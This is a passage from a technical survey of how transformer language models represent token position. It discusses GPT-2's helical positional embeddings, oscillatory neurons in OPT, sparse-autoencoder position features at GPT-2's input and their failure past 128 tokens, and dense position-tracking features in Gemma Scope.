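The helix's third dimension can separate the two. Suppose a unit also has some weight along the axis of the helix, so its input drifts upwards through the text. If the drift adds 0.4 between one range and a later one, the later range is 111 positions wide instead of 61. A unit with most of its weight along the axis receives a steadily rising or falling signal, so it is active only after or only before a certain position. The same curve can therefore produce both oscillatory neurons and the broader patterns that Voita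 and colleagues found, depending on the direction of the weights.

### Position vectors in later layers

Beyond the input, a model has no table of position vectors to inspect, because attention and MLP layers have mixed position with content. Song and Zhong separate the two by averaging. For a given layer, they write the activation in text c at position t as

h_(c,t) = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_(c,t)

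μ is the average activation over all texts and positions. The position-mean vector pos_t is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The vector ctx_c is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ, and the residual is whatever is left. At GPT-2's input, where the activation is E[token] + P[t], the token embeddings average out to nearly the same vector at every position, so pos_t is approximately P[t] minus the average position vector.

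This also means that, ignoring normalisation, a neuron's average input at position t is w · μ + w · pos_t. The other two terms make the input vary between texts.

Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to 512-token texts and left out the first token. They count the input to block 0 as layer 0, so layer 1 is the output of block 0. Their figures for GPT-2 on OpenWebText include the following:

| Layer | Estimated rank of position-mean vectors | Stable rank | Relative norm |
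|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 13 | 1.92 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.88 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 9 | 2.24 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.49 | 0.08 |

The relative norm compares the largest direction of variation in the position-mean vectors with the largest in the full activations. A value near 1 means that the direction in which the activations vary most is almost purely positional, though the activations can still contain other information. The relative norm stays near 1 up to layer 8 on OpenWebText, but on computer code it has already fallen to 0.67 at layer 6.

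In plots of the first two components, the position-mean vectors form a smooth spiral through most of the network. They also stay nearly orthogonal to the context vectors, with an average cosine of about 0.05. Neurons well above block 0 can therefore respond to a range of positions in the same way as neurons at the input. GPT-2's known positional neurons are concentrated in blocks 0 to 2, but the availability of the position signal doesn't explain this, because the signal remains prominent for several more blocks.

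Later layers seem to reshape a spiral inherited from the original embedding, at least in the early blocks. In GPT-2 small, the three main positional directions at layer 2 are within about 10 degrees of those of the original embedding, although the helix in them has a different shape. Song and Zhong reject the explanation that the original embedding simply persists in the residual stream. They fed GPT-2 random tokens and found that activations are about 11 times longer at layer 1 than at layer 0, and that the cosine between the two layers is close to zero. But these measurements concern whole activations, and block 0 could produce both results by adding the same long vector at every position, which would leave the positional part unchanged.

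Llama 2, which uses RoPE, has a much weaker positional component. On OpenWebText, the component's relative norm is about 0.15 from layer 1 to layer 11. Its stable rank is between 1.00 and 1.05, so nearly all of its variation is along a single line. If the signal along that line steadily rises or falls with position, a threshold on it gives only one boundary, between earlier and later positions. Repeated ranges would have to come from the small amount of variation off the line.

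### Why similarity falls and then rises again

When position vectors lie on a circle, the cosine similarity between two of them falls as their positions get further apart, becomes negative and then rises again. Researchers call this pattern ringing, after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in a filtered signal. It also occurs in GPT-2's positional embeddings. One explanation is that the model has to fit many distinguishable vectors into few dimensions.

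Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues developed this argument in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line of text. They consider 150 vectors arranged in a loop. Ideally, each vector would be similar to its near neighbours and orthogonal to all the others, which is easy to achieve in 150 dimensions. They then look for the five-dimensional vectors whose similarities come closest to this ideal.

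The ideal similarities form a matrix in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are sine and cosine waves, and the best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five with the largest eigenvalues. For a single smooth peak, these are a constant, one pair of waves that go round the loop once, and one pair that go round twice. The similarity between two vectors d steps apart then has the form

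s(d) = c0 + c1 · cos(2πd/150) + c2 · cos(4πd/150)

The ideal peak needs many more waves, which cancel one another out at large distances. Without the faster ones, the cancellation is incomplete. In the limiting case of a very narrow peak, the five eigenvalues are equal and c0, c1 and c2 are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The similarity then falls from 1 to zero at 30 steps and reaches −0.25 at about 44. It returns to zero at 60 steps and rises to 0.2 at 75, on the opposite side of the loop. (These figures are calculated from the formula for illustration.)

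A neuron tuned to one of these vectors would receive a strong input at nearby positions and a weaker one on the far side of the loop. It would respond in both ranges if its threshold were low, but only in the first if the threshold were higher. Limited space can therefore produce a second range that the model has no use for.

Arranging position vectors along a straight line would avoid ringing but make neighbouring positions hard to tell apart. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues point out that normalisation removes differences in length, which leaves points on a line spanning an angle of at most π. For 1,024 positions, that is an average of 0.003 radians between neighbours, compared with 0.021 on a circle with a period of 300. On a circle, one rotation also moves every vector forward by the same number of positions, so an attention head can use a single matrix to look a fixed distance back from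 anywhere in the text. Neurons may respond to ranges of positions partly as a side effect of an arrangement that suits attention.

Neither argument explains why neighbouring positions should have similar vectors. The statistics of language are a plausible reason, because the relation between one word and the next is much the same at position 100 as at position 700. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows how such a regularity could shape embeddings. If the co-occurrence of two items depends only on the distance between them, and the items form a loop, the principal components of their embeddings are pairs of sine and cosine waves. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to other symmetries and shows that circles arise when the symmetry is cyclic.

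A text has a beginning and an end, so its positions do not form a loop. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) notes that for such sequences the waves are only approximate and fit best away from the ends. GPT-2's first hundred positions deviate from the helix, which is consistent with this. But the results about waves concern words and numbers, so applying them to positional embeddings is an extrapolation.

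Song and Zhong offer more direct evidence that the training data matters. In GPT-2, the ten slowest waves in each direction account for over 99 per cent of the similarity pattern among position-mean vectors. In a small transformer trained on addition problems, the figure was around 50 per cent, and the pattern had visible breaks. Moving a digit one place changes its value, so neighbouring positions are not interchangeable in a sum as they are in prose. Song and Zhong also proved that a few slow waves can closely approximate smoothly varying similarities, but their theorem assumes smoothness and does not show that training on language will produce it.

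### The case of OPT-125M

Some OPT models appear to contradict the idea that oscillatory neurons come from a circle in the positional embeddings, which implies that models with such neurons should have periodic embeddings. *Giving LLMs too much RoPE* (Luo and Love, 2025) plots the cosine similarity between position vectors in five OPT models, averaged by distance. OPT-350M has a periodic pattern like GPT-2's. The pattern is missing from the 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B models, yet the first three of these have oscillatory neurons.

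The contradiction may be weaker than it looks. Luo and Love judged periodicity from plots, and their conclusion describes the smallest and the larger OPT models as having oscillations on top of a decline with distance. An average over all dimensions can also hide circles. Suppose the position vectors combined ten circles of equal size with ten different periods. The overall similarity at each distance would be the average of ten cosines, which soon drift out of phase and largely cancel. But if a neuron had all its positional weight in the plane of one circle, the other nine would not affect it, and its positional input would be a clean wave.

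The repeated ranges could also arise inside the model. The ten neurons in OPT-125M are in block 1, so block 0 processes the positional embedding before they receive it. Suppose four neurons in block 0 become active at positions 0, 100, 200 and 300, and each one's activation then grows by 1 per position. If a neuron in block 1 weights their activations by 1, −2, 2 and −2, its input rises to 100 at position 100, falls to zero at 200 and rises to 100 again at 300. With a threshold of 80, it is active from 80 to 120 and from 280 to 320. The embedding then only needs to supply a steadily rising signal. The numbers are invented, but OPT does have many neurons that become active after a certain position.

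The positional embedding seems to play some part in either case. Voita and colleagues trained two 125-million-parameter models on the same data, one with positional embeddings and one without, and only the model with them developed oscillatory neurons. This compares a single training run of each model, and it does not show whether the embedding supplies the oscillations directly or only an accurate position signal from which the model builds them.

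The regularity of the ten neurons remains unexplained. On a circle, units with different values of t0 and the same threshold automatically have the same ranges at different offsets. Ranges assembled from separate neurons in block 0 could have any widths and spacings, so something else in training would have to make them match. One could break OPT-125M's positional table down into waves and compare them with the ten neurons' ranges. Replacing block 0's output at each position with its average over all positions, while keeping the original embedding, would then show whether the ranges remain without that block's contribution.

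## Which position features does a sparse autoencoder find at the input of GPT-2?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) at the input to block 0 receives GPT-2's positional embeddings before any attention or MLP layer has changed them. In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau examined one such SAE, trained on GPT-2 small. They found about 50 features that respond to position, most of them active over a single short range of positions.

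Joseph Bloom trained the SAE as one of a set of 12 for the model's residual stream. *GPT2 Small SAEs*, the set's accompanying page, lists an expansion factor of 32, so the SAE turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 24,576 features. Training used 300 million tokens of OpenWebText and an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature activations. According to *0-RES-JB*, an entry in Neuronpedia's online catalogue of SAEs, the features use ReLU and the training texts were 128 tokens long. Training therefore covered only the first 128 of GPT-2's 1,024 position vectors.

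### A complete list of inputs

Every input to this SAE is the sum of one token embedding and one positional embedding. With 50,257 tokens and 128 positions, there are 6,432,896 possible inputs, so a researcher can compute the features' activations on all of them. This is impossible at later layers, where an activation depends on the whole text so far.

The sum also makes the calculation cheap. Before the ReLU, the input to feature i is

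z_i(token, t) = w_i · E[token] + w_i · P[t] + b_i

where w_i is the feature's row of encoder weights and b_i collects the constants. For each feature, 50,257 dot products with tokens and 128 with positions are enough to obtain all 6.4 million values by addition.

We already know that GPT-2's input is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so we learn little about GPT-2 from position features at layer 0. But we can use them to check whether an SAE can separate the two embeddings.

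Chughtai and Lau hypothesised that the separation is complete. In their notation, each feature's activation has the form

f_i(token, t) = g_i(token) + h_i(t)

where either g_i or h_i is zero for every input. A feature would then respond to the token or to the position, but never to both.

The design of the SAE doesn't guarantee this, because the ReLU acts on the sum of the two parts. Suppose a feature's token part is 0.6 for "the", its position part is 0.6 at positions 10 to 20, both are zero otherwise, and the bias is −1. This feature is active only when "the" occurs at those positions. To avoid such combinations, training has to find weights for which one of the two parts hardly varies. GPT-2's token and positional embeddings are almost orthogonal, which makes such weights possible to find.

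### The position score

To find position features, Chughtai and Lau averaged each feature's activation over the whole vocabulary at each position and took the highest of the 128 averages:

s_i = max over t of (1/50,257) · Σ_token f_i(token, t)

Averaging over tokens gives features that respond to particular words a score near zero. A feature with an activation of 10 for one token and zero for all others scores about 0.0002. A feature with an activation of 1 for every token at position 40 scores 1, even if it is inactive at every other position.

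The mutual-information test that Voita and colleagues used for neurons would miss the second feature, because a feature active at exactly one of 128 positions has a mutual information of 0.046 nats, just below their threshold of 0.05. The position score is better suited to finding features for single positions, and it also accounts for activation strength.

But a high score doesn't prove that a feature depends on position, because a feature with an activation of 1 on every token at every position would also score 1. Chughtai and Lau therefore plotted the mean activation of the high-scoring features against position, with the standard deviation over tokens. The standard deviation was small for many of these features, so they respond to position almost regardless of the token.

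A stricter test would calculate the percentage of the variance in each feature's activation that is explained by position. If the hypothesis is correct, this percentage should be close to 0 or 100 for every feature. The complete list of inputs would allow an exact calculation, but the study does not report one.

### About 50 features for 128 positions

The scores fall rapidly from the top of the ranking, and Chughtai and Lau estimate that about 50 features, or 0.2 per cent of the dictionary, are positional. The estimate is approximate because it is based on the shape of the ranking rather than a fixed threshold.

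Before the ReLU, a position feature's input is close to a sine wave as a function of position. It rises above zero only once in the first 128 positions, so the feature is active over one range. GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, and applying a threshold to them should produce this pattern in a window shorter than one turn. Together, the features' ranges cover all 128 positions.

Each of the first few positions has at least one feature of its own, and some have several, while later positions share features with their neighbours. Chughtai and Lau attribute this to the embeddings, which are further apart at the beginning of the text. The early features also have higher activations. Because the score depends on activation size, a count based on it may miss some weak features for later positions.

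Most features in the dictionary represent tokens, which is typical of the first layer. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which analysed 3.5 million features in five models, found that features for a single vocabulary item and its variants are concentrated in layer 0. When Chughtai and Lau held a token fixed and varied its position, the activations of the token's features stayed roughly constant, while weaker position features turned on and off in turn.

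These plots support the hypothesis for the most active features but do not rule out exceptions. The version of the study published on 30 July 2024 described positional and semantic features as "entirely disjoint", and a later version added "(almost)". Neither version gives the number of mixed features. A feature that responds to a few tokens, but more strongly at some positions, would have a low position score and could easily be mistaken for a pure token feature.

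### Why are there fewer features than positions?

Adjacent position vectors have very high cosine similarity. Chughtai and Lau argue that this explains the shared features, because the sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from learning features that are nearly the same.

The L1 penalty can only be part of the reason. It adds up activations, so two identical features at half activation incur the same penalty as one at full activation. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) also mention in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that the L1 loss does not strongly discourage duplicates. This may be why some early positions have several features.

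The encoder is a more basic obstacle to having a separate feature for each position. Like a neuron, it uses a dot product and a threshold, which can hardly separate neighbouring positions, so a feature for position 60 would also be active at 59 and 61.

Even with a perfect encoder, each extra feature would bring less benefit than the one before. Suppose the position vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, and N features with directions of length 1 are evenly spaced round it. Any position vector is then a combination of the two nearest features. If it lies at an angle φ from the midpoint between them, their activations add up to cos φ / cos(π/N). Averaged round the circle, the sum is

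tan(π/N) / (π/N)

It cannot fall below 1, the value for a vector that points exactly along one feature. The figures in the table, calculated from the formula for illustration, show how quickly it approaches 1.

| Features round the circle | Average sum of activations | Reduction from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.218 |
| 16 | 1.013 | 0.042 |
| 32 | 1.003 | 0.010 |
| 64 | 1.001 | 0.002 |

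The reconstruction is exact in every row, so the only benefit of more features is a smaller penalty. Each doubling of the number of features reduces the penalty by roughly a quarter as much as the previous doubling did.

This SAE's dictionary is also less than half the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, so it can't have a separate feature for every token. Each additional position feature leaves one fewer for tokens. The first few position features reduce the loss a lot because every input has a position, whereas most tokens are rare. After a few dozen, another token feature may reduce the loss more than another position feature.

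### Would a wider SAE find more of them?

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more selective ones. Chughtai and Lau suggested position as a simple setting for studying it, and expected the number of position features to change predictably with SAE width. No one appears to have published a direct test as of late 2026.

Michaud and colleagues provide a theory that could make the prediction more specific. They treat SAE training as a problem of allocation. If the i-th part of the data occurs with frequency p_i, and representing it with n_i features leaves a loss of L_i(n_i), the best SAE minimises

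Σ_i p_i · L_i(n_i)

while the n_i add up to the size of the dictionary. For a word that is either present or absent, one feature is enough. A continuous curve can absorb many more. When they trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, the loss continued to fall slightly as features divided the circle into smaller arcs, and it levelled off only after dozens of features.

They worry that common curves could take up features that would otherwise represent rarer things. In their simulation, the most frequent part of the data was a curve whose loss fell slowly as it was given more features, and a dictionary of 100 million features discovered only 3 million distinct parts. But the result depends on the shape of the data. When the vectors varied in length as well as direction, the trained SAEs used only about two features per dimension and gained almost nothing from more. GPT-2's input is closer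 to the plain circle in this respect, because each position always contributes the same vector.

For an ideal circle, adding one more position feature reduces the penalty by an amount proportional to 1/n³, where n is the number of position features. The frequency of the N-th most common token is roughly proportional to 1/N, and so is the benefit of giving it a feature. At the best allocation these two benefits are equal, so n grows with the cube root of N. Widening the SAE from 6,000 to 48,000 features would then double the number of position features. This is a rough calculation, and GPT-2's first hundred positions deviate from the helix, so the actual growth could differ. Measuring it by training SAEs of several widths on layer 0 would take little compute.

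Evidence from later layers is only indirect. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared the most frequently active features of several SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, including SAEs of different widths. The top two features were always the same, one more active towards the end of the text and the other towards the beginning. These broad features evidently appear in SAEs of different widths, but they are unlike the layer 0 features, which cover narrow ranges of positions.

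The training objective may also affect how many position features an SAE finds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared an ordinary SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small with one trained to preserve the model's later computations and its output. In one cluster of features, many of which seem to respond to late positions, 91 came from the ordinary SAE and only 18 from the other. The paper treats this result as tentative, since the second SAE could have position features outside this cluster.

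Even if a wider SAE split the ranges further, that would not show that GPT-2 itself distinguishes the smaller ranges. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that splitting can improve an SAE's training objective without recovering anything new. In one case from GPT-2 small, an SAE spread a position attribute with only two possible values over at least ten features. An attribute with two values cannot be divided more finely, so the additional features must reflect something other than the attribute itself.

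### What happens after token 128

Chughtai and Lau note that at positions beyond the length of the SAE's training texts, its reconstruction can be much worse than a random vector with about the same norm as the activation x. In 768 dimensions, such a vector is nearly orthogonal to x, so its squared error is about 2‖x‖². Replacing the activation with zeros would give an error of only ‖x‖², so the SAE's output at these positions can be less accurate than a vector of zeros.

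Earlier tests of Bloom's SAEs on 1,024-token texts had found the same problem throughout the model. Reconstruction was good up to about token 128 and then got sharply worse, especially in the early layers. Chughtai and Lau used the simple structure of layer 0 to find out why.

They first extended the plots of the position features past token 128. Features that had been active over one range of positions became active again much later, as if the token were near the start of the text. This is expected on a helix, because weights that distinguish one turn from the next would not have helped the SAE within 128 tokens.

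The token features also failed. Their activations were stable up to token 128 and noisier afterwards, and some features activated on the wrong tokens. One feature that should respond to arrows such as "->" also responded to the token "leep" late in the text.

The formula for z_i shows how this can happen. Training adjusts each feature's weights and bias to keep its input below zero for the wrong tokens at positions 0 to 127, but it does not constrain the position part, w_i · P[t], at later positions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arrow feature's input for "leep" is −0.1 during training and the position part is 0.3 higher at token 600. The input is then 0.2, so the feature activates. The position part rises by the same 0.3 for every token, so the feature first activates falsely on tokens that were already close to the threshold.

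The SAE has no features for the new position vectors, so it cannot reconstruct them. These vectors also activate features that represent something else. Chughtai and Lau thought a little more training on longer texts might fix this, but they did not try it.

This explanation is less certain for later layers, where activations have much larger norms and the original positional embedding is only a small part of them. But the position signal remains prominent well into the middle of GPT-2, so an SAE trained on short texts would also receive unfamiliar position vectors there when run on longer ones.

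Chughtai and Lau say that SAEs trained on Pythia, which uses RoPE, do not seem to have this problem. They cannot have it at layer 0, because a token's input vector there is the same at every position. The evidence is weaker at later layers. In one comparison, an SAE for Pythia-70M still worked on longer texts, but it had been trained on texts of varying length, so the position encoding was not the only difference. Chughtai and Lau conclude that the failure may not matter much for modern models, which no longer use learned absolute embeddings. It does matter when interpreting the GPT-2 SAE's features from examples in longer texts, where a feature for arrows can appear to respond to unrelated words.

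### What a list of features leaves out

Each position feature has a simple and accurate description, such as "active from position 40 to 46". Chughtai and Lau object that a list of such descriptions does not explain how GPT-2 represents position, because it omits the arrangement of the features' directions, which follows the curve of the positional embeddings. The decoder matrix contains that arrangement, but a large matrix of numbers does not explain the representation either.

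A reader could not tell from fifty separate labels, for example, that an attention head could use a single rotation to look a fixed distance back from any position.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found the same problem with other concepts that have continuous or cyclic values, such as years, temperatures and days of the week, in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE could represent the curve formed by a concept's values compactly, with a small, fixed group of features that together span the dimensions the curve occupies. All five types of SAE they trained instead spread each curve over many partly redundant features, each active on a limited part of it. Most of the SAEs represented years with some features that repeat every ten years and others that depend on the decade.

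Someone looking for a similar curve without knowing its shape beforehand can't assume that features for neighbouring parts of the curve have similar directions. In tests on three known concepts, comparing directions did not reliably show which features belonged together. Statistics on which features are active together, or exclude one another, worked better. At GPT-2's input, the correct curve is available for comparison, so Chughtai and Lau could match each position feature to the embedding at its peak. This is seldom possible for features deeper in a model.

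### One SAE and no causal test

Chughtai and Lau describe their study as an informal research note based on a few days' work. It covers one SAE of one model, and another SAE might well divide the positions differently. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared SAEs for GPT-2 small that differed only in their random starting weights. About 55 per cent of features had a close match in the other SAE when each SAE had 12,288 features, and about 83 per cent did when each had 3,072. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such differences arise because a curve can be divided into ranges in many equally good ways, and this explanation applies directly to position. The general pattern of narrow early features and wider later ones is therefore more likely to recur than the exact boundaries.

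The 128-token limit is a more serious restriction because it leaves out seven-eighths of GPT-2's positions, and most of those it includes are in the irregular first stretch of the helix. An SAE trained on full-length texts might have features that cover wider ranges at later positions, or features that become active once per turn of the helix, like the oscillatory neurons in OPT.

The study also did not change any of these features to test whether GPT-2 uses them. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* did change the positional embeddings, but for a different purpose. It found that the average activation of all features rises and falls with position, and that this wave disappears if the embeddings are set to zero or shuffled. After shuffling, every position still has a distinct vector, but its neighbours no longer have similar ones. This shows that the wave depends on the order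 of the embeddings, but not what later layers do with it.

The closest causal test comes from image models. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that divide an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and add a learned positional embedding to each patch. They trained SAEs with 3,840 features on the input to block 2. In the main model, 20 features responded to position, and most covered one or two adjacent rows or columns. Far fewer features than positions were needed because a row and a column together identify a patch.

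Mannes and colleagues then swapped the values of these features between patches of the same image, which gave each patch the wrong position but left the pixels unchanged. As a control, they took the values from the patch at the same position in another image, which kept the position correct. The control reduced classification accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. Giving patches the wrong position reduced it by a further 24 to 31 points in the three models that could be tested, so the position these features encode affects the output.

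That result may not hold for GPT-2, since recognising an object and predicting a word may depend on position in different ways. The position features found in the image models were also incomplete. When Mannes and colleagues removed them but restored everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct, a linear probe could still identify the exact position of 57 to 93 per cent of patches. Chughtai and Lau's 50 features may likewise miss some of the positional information at GPT-2's input, but Chughtai and Lau did not measure how much.

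## Which position features appear after the first layers?

After the first layers, some SAE features vary gradually with position instead of marking a narrow range of positions. Sun and colleagues found such features in Gemma 2 2B while studying dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. An SAE is meant to describe each token with a few specific features, so researchers had wondered whether dense ones reflect anything in the model or are artefacts of SAE training.

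The study used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection. There is one SAE for the residual stream after each block, with about 16,000 features. In this section, "layer 5" means the output of block 5. Gemma uses RoPE, so its position features cannot come from a table of positional embeddings.

### Measuring distance from three boundaries

Sun and colleagues ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. At every token, they projected the residual stream x onto each dense feature's decoder vector d_i:

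projection = d_i · x

They used this projection instead of the feature's activation because the activation is zero below the feature's threshold. They expected the direction to carry information about position both above and below the threshold.

For each feature, they then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the projection and each of three distances: the number of tokens since the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. Spearman's ρ correlates the ranks of the values, so it is 1 if the projection always rises with distance, even if not in a straight line, and −1 if it always falls. In plots of ρ, groups of features stood apart from the rest, and Sun and colleagues classed a feature as tracking a distance if |ρ| for that distance exceeded 0.4.

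A correlation of 0.4 over five million tokens is very unlikely to arise by chance, but the threshold is still loose. A feature that only just passes shares 16 per cent of the variance in its ranks with distance (0.4 squared is 0.16), so it may depend more on the text than on position.

### Sentence, paragraph and context trackers

Sentence and paragraph trackers are prominent before layer 10. Context trackers, which follow absolute position, occur throughout the model.

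In layer 5, for example, feature 4341 has a high projection at the beginnings of sentences and also responds strongly to topic sentences, which introduce the subject of a paragraph. Feature 8680 marks the beginnings of paragraphs, and feature 697 tracks position in the whole input.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the paragraph feature, feature 8680, follows real paragraph breaks rather than simply counting tokens since the last newline. When they inserted extra newlines that changed only the formatting, the feature did not respond to them. They illustrate this with an example but do not measure how reliably it holds across texts.

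They suggest that these features are dense because position is relevant to every prediction. For example, predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the model is. But the model makes its prediction at the top of the network, and the sentence trackers are prominent only in the lower layers. Later layers may turn the distance into something closer to the output, such as an estimate of whether the sentence could end here. They may also keep the distance in a form the test does not detect.

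Because a new paragraph also begins a new sentence, features with a high ρ for full stops tend to have a high ρ for newlines too. Sun and colleagues counted features that passed both tests as sentence trackers, so their chart of feature types understates how many features track paragraphs. Comparing only tokens that are equally far from the last full stop would show whether a feature also depends on position in the paragraph.

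The SAE could also create some of this overlap. Suppose the model stores sentence position s and paragraph position p along two perpendicular directions. Two features that follow (s + p)/√2 and (s − p)/√2 can reconstruct them just as well as features for s and p. Sparsity normally helps an SAE find the right directions, but it helps little when both signals are present at nearly every token. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense features may span the right subspace without matching the individual directions the model uses.

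Wording is another possible confound. Sentences tend to open with certain words, and articles with introductions, so a feature that detects this wording would also correlate with distance. Cutting the same document at different starting points could test the context trackers. Unlike a feature for introductions, a true context tracker should start again at each cut.

### What a rank correlation misses

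The GPT-2 features that Chughtai and Lau found at the input respond to short ranges of positions. The search in Gemma considered only dense features, so it would have missed most features of this kind. For example, a feature active from position 40 to 46 of a 128-token text is active on about 5 per cent of tokens, which is too few to count as dense.

A wider range can make a feature dense, but Spearman's ρ detects only an overall rise or fall. Suppose a feature's projection takes one high value over part of the text and one low value everywhere else. If w is the share of positions at which it is high, and c is the average of those positions as a fraction of the text's length, then

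ρ = √12 · (c − ½) · √(w / (1 − w))

The table applies this formula to a 1,024-token text, for illustration.

| Where the projection is high | ρ with position | Classed as a tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Second half | 0.87 | Yes |
| Last third | 0.82 | Yes |
| Last tenth | 0.52 | Yes |
| Middle third | 0 | No |
| Positions 250 to 350 | −0.24 | No |
| Every second eighth of the text | 0.22 | No |

A feature that fires only in the middle third of positions depends entirely on position, yet its ρ is zero because the rise and the fall cancel out. The mutual-information test that Voita and colleagues used on neurons would give it 0.64 nats, far above their threshold of 0.05. But that test misses steadily rising signals, for which ρ would be 1.

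The contrast between narrow ranges in GPT-2 and gradual signals in Gemma may therefore come partly from the methods, but it could also reflect a real difference between the models. In Llama 2, another RoPE model, Song and Zhong's position-mean vectors vary almost entirely along a single line, which makes features that respond to a middle range of positions unlikely. Plotting the mean activation of every Gemma feature against position, dense or not, would help show how much of the contrast is real.

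### Why dense features come in opposite pairs

Many dense features have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of [ cos(enc_i, enc_j) · cos(dec_i, dec_j) ]

Here enc and dec are the features' encoder and decoder vectors. For two exactly opposite features, both cosines are −1, so their product, the score, is 1. Identical features would also score 1, but a check for such duplicates found none. Most features active on more than 30 per cent of tokens score above 0.9. The same trend appears in GPT-2 small and in SAEs of a different type.

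The pairs arise because an SAE's activations cannot be negative, so a signal that runs in both directions along a line from a midpoint needs one feature for each direction. For a signal that follows position, one feature would be active early in the text and the other late.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proved that two features are enough for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty to represent any signal x along a single line. The penalty is the average activation. If the SAE's bias supplies a constant value b, the two features only have to add or subtract the difference, so the penalty is proportional to the average of |x − b|, which is smallest when b is the median of x. For a signal that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the text, a single feature starting from 0 has an average activation of 0.5, while a pair starting from the median, 0.5, has an average total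 activation of 0.25.

If a signal is at its minimum on more than half of all tokens, the median equals the minimum and one feature is enough. A signal for a short range of positions meets this condition, which would explain why a narrow position feature needs no opposite, while a context tracker does. The theorem does not strictly cover Gemma Scope, whose SAEs limit the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

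The SAE therefore creates the pairs, even if the line itself exists in the model. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduced an SAE that allows negative activations, so one feature can represent both ends of a line. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear with this kind of SAE.

They were also absent from the ten densest features that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. Six of the ten had plausible interpretations, including newlines, commas, places where a sentence might end and places where it is unlikely to end. The last two are nearly opposite in meaning, but their directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Anthropic had often assumed that dense features were noise, and had reason to expect such a large dictionary to split them into sparser ones.

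### Does the density come from the model?

Sun and colleagues tested whether SAE training creates dense features. They trained an SAE at layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and identified the subspace that its dense features span. They then removed this subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features.

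With dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 features, the new SAE learned far fewer dense features than the original, while the control still learned many. Longer training did not eliminate dense features, as their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps. If the training procedure produced dense features regardless of the data, the new SAE should have learned others from the remaining activations. The density of these features evidently depends on a particular part of the residual stream.

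However, layer 25 is a poor place to test position features, because sentence and paragraph trackers are prominent only before layer 10. The dense features of the last few layers span very different directions from those of the early layers. In the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 25, about 20 per cent of dense features promote or suppress next tokens that begin with a particular letter, and about 40 per cent have encoder vectors that lie partly in directions with little direct effect on the choice of the next token. Repeating the experiment at layer 5 would show whether these trackers also depend on a dense part of the residual stream.

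The experiment also cannot show that each dense feature corresponds to something the model uses. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reported that SAEs with different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but divide it into different features. A context tracker from one SAE might therefore have no exact counterpart in another, even though both reconstruct the same information about position.

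Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 97 per cent of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2 lies along one direction, because a few activations are extremely large. Each SAE rebuilt that direction from a different set of partly aligned features. On average, 47 of the 50 features whose removal most harmed the model's predictions had no match in a second SAE. How an SAE splits the direction into features therefore depends on chance in training, although the direction itself is a real property of GPT-2.

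Gemma 2 2B is much less affected. Its largest direction accounts for 78 per cent of the variance, and 87 per cent of the 50 most important features had a match in another SAE. But Delisle and Tan selected features by importance rather than density, so the 87 per cent figure does not measure how reliably the position trackers recur.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. They steered the model's text generation with features that seem to follow the current topic, and removed other features to see how this changed the uncertainty of its predictions. They did not intervene on the position trackers, so the evidence for those features is correlational.

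### Training SAEs without dense features

Some SAE developers try to prevent dense features from forming. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, explain that the usual penalty on the number of active features does not discourage dense ones. The average number of active features per token is the sum of all the features' activation frequencies, so one feature that is active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as fifty features that are each active on 1 per cent.

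They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. With f_i for the frequency of feature i, the penalty is proportional to

Σ_i (f_i + f_i² / f_0)

where f_0 sets the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. If f_0 is 0.1, the feature that is active on half of all tokens now costs 3.0, and the fifty rarer ones together cost 0.55.

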